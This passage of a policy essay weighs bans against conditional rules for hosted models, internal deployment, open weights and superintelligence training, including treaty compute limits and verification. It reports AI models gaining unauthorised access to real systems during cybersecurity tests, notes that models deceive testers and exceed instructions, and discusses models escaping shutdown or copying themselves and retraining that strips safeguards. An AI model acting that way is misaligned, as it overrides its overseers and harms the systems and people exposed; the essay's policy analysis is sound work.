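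Permitted uses will spread as developers connect models to email, bank accounts and company software. Developers can test each new connection before offering it, and a regulator could require a new review when a model becomes able to take new kinds of action. Low prices matter less than they do for software that people run privately. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra did, but every customer still has to go through a provider that can refuse the request.

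If a hosted model proves dangerous, its developer can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. That won't undo an attack that has already happened, so the safeguards against biological attacks have to be much stricter than those against ordinary fraud.

A ban on hosted models would be easy to enforce against large companies, because nobody can secretly sell a service to millions of people. But some users would move to open-weight models, which they can run without a provider monitoring their use. The ban would also take away a tool that people use for programming, research and much else.

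Conditions are a better choice than a ban for hosted services, provided that outsiders check the safeguards. A mass-casualty attack, or a near miss, would be strong evidence against this conclusion if a hosted model gave essential help while its safeguards worked as designed. If a safeguard had been switched off by mistake, better audits would be the first remedy.

### Using a model only inside the company

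An internal model has no outside customers who might complain, and the public may not know it exists. The company's records can still reveal violations later. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

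The first search missed a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it seven months later, in August, while preparing transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The logs made the discovery possible, but Anthropic didn't find the incident until it was preparing to show transcripts to an outside reader.

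These incidents also show that a rule about release can come too late, because the harm happened during testing, before any customer was involved. According to a comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues, neither California's law nor the EU's requires developers to report near misses. Such reports would be among the most useful warnings from inside a company.

Anthropic argues in its risk report that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use. An agent inside the company may be able to reach its code, its security systems and the training of its next model. But Calvin complains that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on internal deployment. California does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess the risks of internal use, but this is much weaker oversight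 than an inspection.

Staff can give a model more responsibility without any public decision. Calvin notes that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Each increase may look reasonable compared with the last. A written limit on what internal agents may do, with an outside review before anyone raises it, would make these increases visible.

Such a rule is practical because there are few frontier companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of their internal agents, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A regulator could station inspectors at every frontier company, which would be impossible for millions of users.

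Managers can usually shut down a misbehaving agent, but they would struggle to undo the damage if an agent had corrupted the training of later models or if thieves had copied the weights. Security therefore has to be one of the conditions from the start.

A ban on all internal use would be almost the same as a ban on training, since a developer can't test a model without running it. It would also stop the developer from using the model to find security flaws or study the model's own faults. Conditions can probably govern internal use of today's models, although current conditions barely address it. That conclusion would change if embedded inspectors found serious misconduct that didn't appear in the logs, or if developers cut off the inspectors' access when the findings became inconvenient.

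### Publishing the weights

As with nudification tools built on open-weight models, anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement. The developer can remove the weights from its own website and ask other sites to do the same, but it can't delete copies on private drives and usually doesn't know who made them.

Publication also removes or weakens most of the safeguards.

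| Safeguard | Hosted service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening each request | The developer controls it | The user decides whether to have any |
| Closing an account | Stops that account | There is no account to close |
| Training the model to refuse | Works with the other safeguards | Further training can weaken it |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Limits what the model knows | Further training can put some of it back |
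| Withdrawing the model | Reaches every user | Reaches only people who have no copy yet |

Further training means adjusting an existing model with new examples. It costs far less than building a model from nothing, because the model already has its general skills. Researchers use it to adapt a model to a language or a medical speciality, but other people can also use it to change what the model will do.

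A developer can also try to reduce the danger before publication by leaving cyberattack material out of a model's training. Suppose this lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. The model would fail twice as many tasks, but if its predecessor had scored only 30%, the removal would undo only a sixth of the improvement. Hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. The method may work better for specialised knowledge, such as how to handle a particular pathogen.

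The published model will also become cheaper to use. The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has been falling steeply. If it fell tenfold a year, a harmful project that needed $10,000 of computing today would need $1,000 in a year and $100 in two years. Computing is only part of the cost of most attacks, so the total cost would fall more slowly.

Conditions on how people use published weights do badly on the first five questions. A licence can forbid weapons work, but nobody sees a private user break it, and an inspector who found the weights would learn almost nothing about what their owner used them for. Permitted uses can spread without anyone's approval, many people could break the licence, and nobody can recall the model after the first serious misuse.

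A condition on publication itself is easier to enforce, because an evaluator can check it beforehand. The evaluator would measure what the model can do after skilled people have retrained a copy for dangerous tasks, rather than whether the original refuses such tasks. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way before publishing them in August 2025. Under such a rule, a developer would have to show that the retrained copy stayed below the threshold, and could not rely on safeguards that users can remove.

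### Would a ban on publication hold?

A ban on publishing dangerous weights would be much easier to enforce than a ban on spyware. A developer who publishes a model wants people to find it, so the authorities would notice almost every violation. The developer is also usually a company that the authorities can identify, locate and penalize.

The release of model weights is hard to govern because one publisher can supply the whole world. If nine of ten developers stopped publishing weights and the tenth published an equally capable model, users everywhere could switch to it. By contrast, the harm from a weapon might fall by half if half the countries that used it gave it up.

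The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. A ban that covered only the United States and Europe would leave the Chinese models available. It might still delay the next advance in models that anyone can run privately, and software companies could use the delay to fix flaws found with the strongest hosted models. A ban could prevent publication, rather than delay it, only if China joined.

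### The case for open release

Supporters of open release say it lets outsiders study a model directly. This is a substantial benefit while evaluators still can't tell why a model behaved well in a test. A researcher with the weights can examine the model's internal workings and repeat an experiment after the company has withdrawn the hosted version. But much of this research can use models that are a few months old, and developers could give vetted researchers secure access to newer ones. Developers would then decide who could scrutinize their newer models, unless the law gave that decision to someone else.

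Published weights also protect privacy. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a technology company. It rarely needs the most dangerous model for this, so a threshold that exempted ordinary open models would preserve most of the benefit.

Competition would suffer more. A business that can run its own model doesn't depend on a supplier that might raise prices or change the product. A ban at the frontier would strengthen the few companies that sell hosted access. Those companies have an interest in calling open models dangerous, which is a good reason to let an independent body set the threshold.

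Finally, supporters argue that a new release adds little risk if similar models are already public. This is true of a close copy of an existing model. If criminals can already download a capable Chinese model, banning an equivalent European one would greatly harm its developer and protect hardly anyone.

The argument that a release adds little risk beyond that of models already public fails for the first model to make a dangerous skill widely available. It can also mislead when developers apply it to a series of small increases. If each release raises the risk by 5% above that of the models already public, ten releases raise it by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The comparison should therefore include a fixed starting point as well as the latest competitor, just as an auditor compares a police camera's current uses with the original list of uses.

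### Where to set the limit on weights

If a model's weights could help someone cause a mass-casualty attack, no condition on their use after publication would keep the risk tolerable. Governments should therefore impose a moratorium, forbidding publication until a stated condition is met. The condition could be that independent teams try to retrain the model to give such help and fail, or that outside defences, such as compulsory screening of DNA orders, have improved enough to make its help much less useful. Developers should remain free to publish models that cannot give such help even after retraining.

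The case for a moratorium is weaker for hacking. Most cyberattacks do limited damage, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. For models with strong hacking skills, a fixed delay between hosted release and publication would suit better than a moratorium, because the hosted period would show how people misuse the models and give defenders time to prepare. If an open model gave essential help to an attack that shut down hospitals or power grids across a country, that would justify moving hacking into the stricter category.

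New evidence could also justify loosening the rule. If safeguards inside the weights survived determined retraining by several independent teams, publishing a model would become much more like hosting it. If China's developers kept publishing models above the threshold, a moratorium elsewhere would prevent too little to be justified. Governments would then do better to work on an agreement with China and on defences against the models already in circulation.

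## Applying the test to the training of superhuman AI

Rules about release come too late if the danger begins in training. A model much more capable than its developers might deceive them, or copy itself elsewhere, before anyone decides whether to release it. Several groups have therefore proposed banning companies from training superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual work.

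### Three proposals for prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 and had almost 65,000 signatures within weeks. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

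Signatories have interpreted that sentence differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with a 2023 call for a temporary pause. The sentence calls for a moratorium, because the prohibition would end once two conditions were met. But it doesn't say who would decide whether they had been met, a gap that also weakens the proposed moratoria on heritable genome editing.

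The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, has more than 300 prominent signatories. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for, such as deciding to launch nuclear weapons. These red lines would be categorical bans, but the campaign doesn't endorse any particular one. This probably helped it attract signatures, but it also means governments have no specific ban to accept or refuse. A year later, three organisations involved in the campaign were more specific in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urged limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

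The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that limits training by the total number of calculations a run performs.

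| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve it, and an international technical body can pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, unless the technical body exempts it, for example for medical technology |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

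Owners would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored building. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would restrict research on better training methods too.

Only the third and fourth rows are prohibitions, and the second is a strict conditional rule. The treaty has no end date. The accompanying paper suggests conditions that might justify lifting the limits, including a research field with years of success at making AI do what its developers intend. However, the treaty's articles do not include those conditions, and either the United States or China could veto any change. The treaty is meant as a moratorium, but as drafted it could easily last as long as a ban.

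### Declaring, licensing and the Manchester Compact

The mildest conditional rule would let developers train whatever they liked as long as they declared large runs in advance and let others monitor them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines such an agreement between the United States and China. It would give each side warning of what the other was building without limiting either. A licensing system would go further, because a regulator could refuse permission for a run or stop one already under way.

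Britain's proposal sets broad principles. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
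- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

None of these forbids any training run, but the first could have that effect if a regulator enforced it literally. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, the day before Burnham spoke, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to him that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If developers had to meet that guardrail before training a more capable model, none could do so today, and the guardrail would work as a moratorium. It would not stop any developer if they only had to promise to try to meet it.

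Under the strongest conditional rule, developers would need a licence for every large training run. Inspectors would check the chips, and outside evaluators would test the unfinished model at fixed points, with the power to halt the run. The draft treaty already describes most of these measures for its middle band.

### How large a project could hide

Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find any data centre equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

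How much this matters depends on where the limit is. By their figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If larger clusters are equally efficient, the times for other sizes follow.

| H100s in the cluster | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Difficult | About 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | About 3 years |
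| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | About 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | Under 3 hours | 12 days |

A training limit of 10²⁶ operations, which California's law uses to define a frontier model, would be fairly easy to enforce, because anyone breaking it would need either a cluster that others could find or several years of computing. To enforce the treaty's limit of 10²⁴, inspectors would have to find clusters a hundred times smaller.

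Inspectors could also watch the supply of chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. This is a better chokepoint than regulators have for most technologies in the earlier cases. It gives them less control over chips already sold, though, and China is developing its own supply chain.

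### Six layers of verification

An inspector who finds a data centre still has to establish what its chips are doing, because the same cluster can train a new model, run an old one for millions of customers or analyse intelligence for an army. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's task into four parts. Two are to check whether a developer trained and ran its models as it declared, and whether those models, data and code have the properties the rule requires. The other two are to look for undeclared work in known data centres and in hidden ones.

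They then describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle do the whole job.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it ran | The manufacturer or owner might have tampered with it, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have checked copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
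| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done | Nobody has solved some of the technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff can report a violation safely | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors compare what different employees tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the others | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

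The last three layers need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get round the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

Having several layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each have a 40% chance of exposing a secret training run, the chance that at least one does is about 78% (1 − 0.6³). But if a government staffs its secret project with 50 loyal people who have all rehearsed the same story, whistleblowing and interviews would tend to fail together, and the chance of exposure would be much closer to 40%.

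Simpler rules leave less to verify. To enforce a rule about what a model can do, inspectors have to identify the right model and test it reliably. To enforce a cap on the size of training runs, they need to know how much computing went into training, but they don't have to test the model. The simplest rule would require certain chips to be switched off. An inspector could check that with a power meter without learning anything about the owner's work, and the draft treaty requires a shutdown wherever other methods aren't good enough. But a shutdown, though easiest to verify, also sacrifices the most, because it ends everything useful the chips were doing.

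### Better monitoring can mean better spying

Daley's argument starts from the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where access that reassures one state can expose the other. A monitor that records how a data centre uses its chips could reveal how fast a country can expand its computing and which buildings do military work. AI makes this worse because a program that spots a forbidden run in the monitoring data can also work out a laboratory's schedule from it. A state must also consider what a rival's future software might find in the records it hands over today.

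According to Daley, a government that fears spying limits the data it provides, which leaves its rival less sure that the government is complying. The rival's politicians then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore make agreement harder.

Governments have to decide how much risk of undetected cheating to accept, and no instrument can settle that for them. In the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a political judgment, and the two sides never agreed on one. That year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

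Daley supports this with history and reasoning rather than measurements, so his evidence shows how an agreement could fail but not how likely that is. One counterexample is the sensor at the exit of a Soviet missile factory, which improved monitoring and revealed less than an inspector inside would have. Daley proposes a similar remedy, in which systems report only whether a state is complying and let that state check what they recorded. He says it is conjecture whether this would work against a hostile government.

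The argument applies to bans as well as conditions, but it is a greater problem for conditions that require more disclosure. A licensing inspector has to see the training code, the data and the unfinished model, which are the secrets a developer most wants to protect. On the other hand, a leading country has less reason to accept a cap than a duty to declare its training runs. It might refuse both if it expected its lead to bring a lasting advantage.

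### How a computing limit loses its force

Developers have cut the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, according to a 2024 study cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model a year from now that takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train today, and two years from now, one that takes 9 × 10²⁴.

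| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a run of 10²⁴ matches one of 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times, if limits on research work fairly well | About 11 years |
| 3 times, the measured trend | About 4 years |
| 10 times, if AI speeds up the research | 2 years |

At the measured rate, a regulator who starts with a limit of 10²⁶ operations would therefore have to lower it to 10²⁴ in about four years to keep the same models out of reach. At first, someone who wanted to train a banned model in four months would need 10,000 H100s, which others could probably detect. Four years later, 100 would be enough. A computing limit gets harder to enforce every year because more people are able to break it.

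Progress can also jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, which amounted to nearly two years of progress at once. This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as training. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, so governments could know who most of them are. But a few people can work on a new method without a large building, and restricting what scientists may study is one of the treaty's most serious drawbacks.

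Developers can also make a model more capable after training by giving it more computing power for each problem. Suppose a model solves a hard programming task 2% of the time and a test shows whether the program works. In 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one success is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The model hasn't changed, and no training limit applies. This method needs an easy way to recognise a right answer, so it helps much more with software than with judging whether a policy is wise. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use extra computing power more efficiently. Daley concludes that training limits can serve as a warning sign for now but not as a permanent measure of capability.

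### When use becomes development

The draft treaty would let people keep running existing models. The reasoning in 2025 was that this was fairly safe, because the models of that time didn't seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That is harder to believe now. According to Faisal, OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September 2026 at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic's models lead about a quarter of its AI development tasks. Running a model, which the treaty would allow, is therefore becoming part of developing the next one.

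Monitoring would then have to cover what models do as well as how developers train them. Scher and colleagues accept this and say that such monitoring would be more invasive and might become impossible. They use this as a reason to stop soon, but it also casts doubt on whether their 2025 design would work unchanged if governments adopted it today.

A licensing system would face the same problem, and its limits could also rise gradually with each approved training run. A treaty cap is harder to loosen, at least openly, if both leading countries have to agree.

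### Whether a bad run can be undone

An oversized training run does no permanent harm by itself. Inspectors who find one can stop it and delete the unfinished model. They lose that chance if someone copies the model first, or if it becomes capable enough to prevent people from shutting it down. Daley points out that detecting a run after that point provides information but no warning, so monitoring has to work during training.

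Nobody knows where that point lies. Developers can't confidently predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, which is why Scher and colleagues would limit computing power instead of capability. This uncertainty is the main difference from the earlier cases. Under a licensing system, the first disaster might come from a developer that declared its training run, admitted the inspectors, passed every test and still produced a model that nobody could control.

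The evidence that this could happen is mixed. Models already deceive testers and exceed their instructions, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent it. The claim that such faults could lead to a permanent loss of human control rests on argument, since no model has come near causing one. Expert estimates of the odds are guesses, though some come from people with a commercial interest in lower numbers. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction at 10% or more, assuming that AI came to outperform people at every task. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10–25%.

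### Objections to a ban

The most common objection to a ban is that rivals would carry on. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years. They therefore argue that a ban must start with both countries and then cover everyone. That answers the objection to a ban by one country but leaves open how to get the other country to agree.

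Enforcement against a country that refuses is the draft treaty's most dangerous part. It begins with sanctions but allows sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Under the treaty, members should not regard such strikes as provocation. A nuclear power whose data centres were bombed might still see it as provocation and retaliate, so the ban could itself cause a catastrophe. The threat is also more credible against a small country than against either of the two countries that matter most.

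A second objection is that a ban would delay benefits such as new medicines. The draft treaty keeps existing models available and exempts specialised tools, and many signatories of the 2025 statement say that such tools can provide most of what people want from AI. They may be underestimating the loss, because a general model might make discoveries that a specialised one would miss. Whether a ban is worth that loss depends as much on how well it is observed as on how large the danger is. Suppose the delay would do 30 units of harm, a catastrophe would do 10,000, and a ban would halve the chance of a catastrophe. The ban is then worthwhile if that chance exceeds 0.6% (30 ÷ 5,000). The expert estimates are well above that, but if a ban were so poorly observed that it removed only a hundredth of the risk, the chance would have to exceed 30%.

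Critics also fear that a ban would concentrate power. The draft would give two governments a veto over most large-scale training in the world, and officials would track chips and researchers. The drafters reply that without a ban, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned the Human Rights Council in September that a few men already have nearly unlimited control over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Both dangers are real. A treaty could reduce the risk it creates by adding other countries to its council and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

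Finally, there is no agreed definition of superintelligence. In the 2025 statement, the term means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. In the draft treaty, it means AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody can safely test for. The treaty therefore presumes that any unauthorised training run over its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors can count computing operations instead of applying the definition. This works only as long as the number of operations is a good guide to capability. National laws offer few alternatives. Schwab and colleagues found that existing prohibitions address what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

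### Governments and companies in late 2026

At the UN General Assembly in September, several leaders called for reining in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for practical solutions. The US president did not join them, judging by the title of Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). On 24 November the UN secretary-general urged countries to establish safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Countries will therefore almost certainly not reach an agreement by the end of 2026, the red lines campaign's deadline.

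The United States and China have agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This is a categorical ban, but on something neither wanted to do. Several prominent Chinese scientists and the Chinese AI company Z.ai signed the call for red lines, though their signatures don't commit the Chinese government. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to halt development, and companies in both countries have released stronger models since.

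Britain has publicly gone further than any other country with a large AI sector, but it asks for control, openness and checks rather than a halt. It also has little power to impose a halt, since American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models.

None of the leading AI companies has stopped training, though OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security both signed the call for red lines. The call doesn't commit them to any particular limit. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in late November and asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with the AI Security Institute. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. A company that thinks this way might accept a rule that also bound all its competitors, even though it would never stop on its own.

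### Verdict on the seven questions

| Question | Answer for the strongest conditional rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can anyone see forbidden training? | Yes, if it needs about 10,000 chips or more; perhaps not if it needs fewer than 1,000 | High for large runs, low for small ones |
| 2. Can inspectors tell it from permitted work? | Partly today, and much better if the new monitoring devices work | Medium |
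| 3. Will permitted uses spread? | Probably, because running models is already part of developing them | Medium |
| 4. How many could break the rule, and how cheaply? | Few today, but many more in about four years unless efficiency gains slow | High for today, medium for the forecast |
| 5. Can anyone undo the first violation? | Yes until someone copies the model or loses control of it, and perhaps never afterwards | Medium, but low on when that point comes |
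| 6. Would a ban hold better? | Yes, if the United States and China both enforce it; a ban in one country would gain only months | Medium |
| 7. Do the losses it prevents outweigh what it forfeits? | Probably, if existing models stay available and the ban removes a large share of the risk | Low to medium |

On the first four questions, conditions do better for training than for spyware or published weights. They fail because nobody can yet test the most important condition, that developers can control what they are about to create. The United States and China should therefore agree to a moratorium on training runs larger than those already completed. The agreement should name a scientific panel to judge when that condition can be tested, and should lower the limit as efficiency improves. Until they agree, both countries should declare and monitor large runs, because a moratorium would need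 the same inspectors and chip registers. Licensing would be justified instead if a method of control kept working as independent teams tried to defeat it on successively stronger models. It would also be justified if there were clear evidence that one country was training in secret and the other could not stop it, because the moratorium would then restrain only the country that obeyed.
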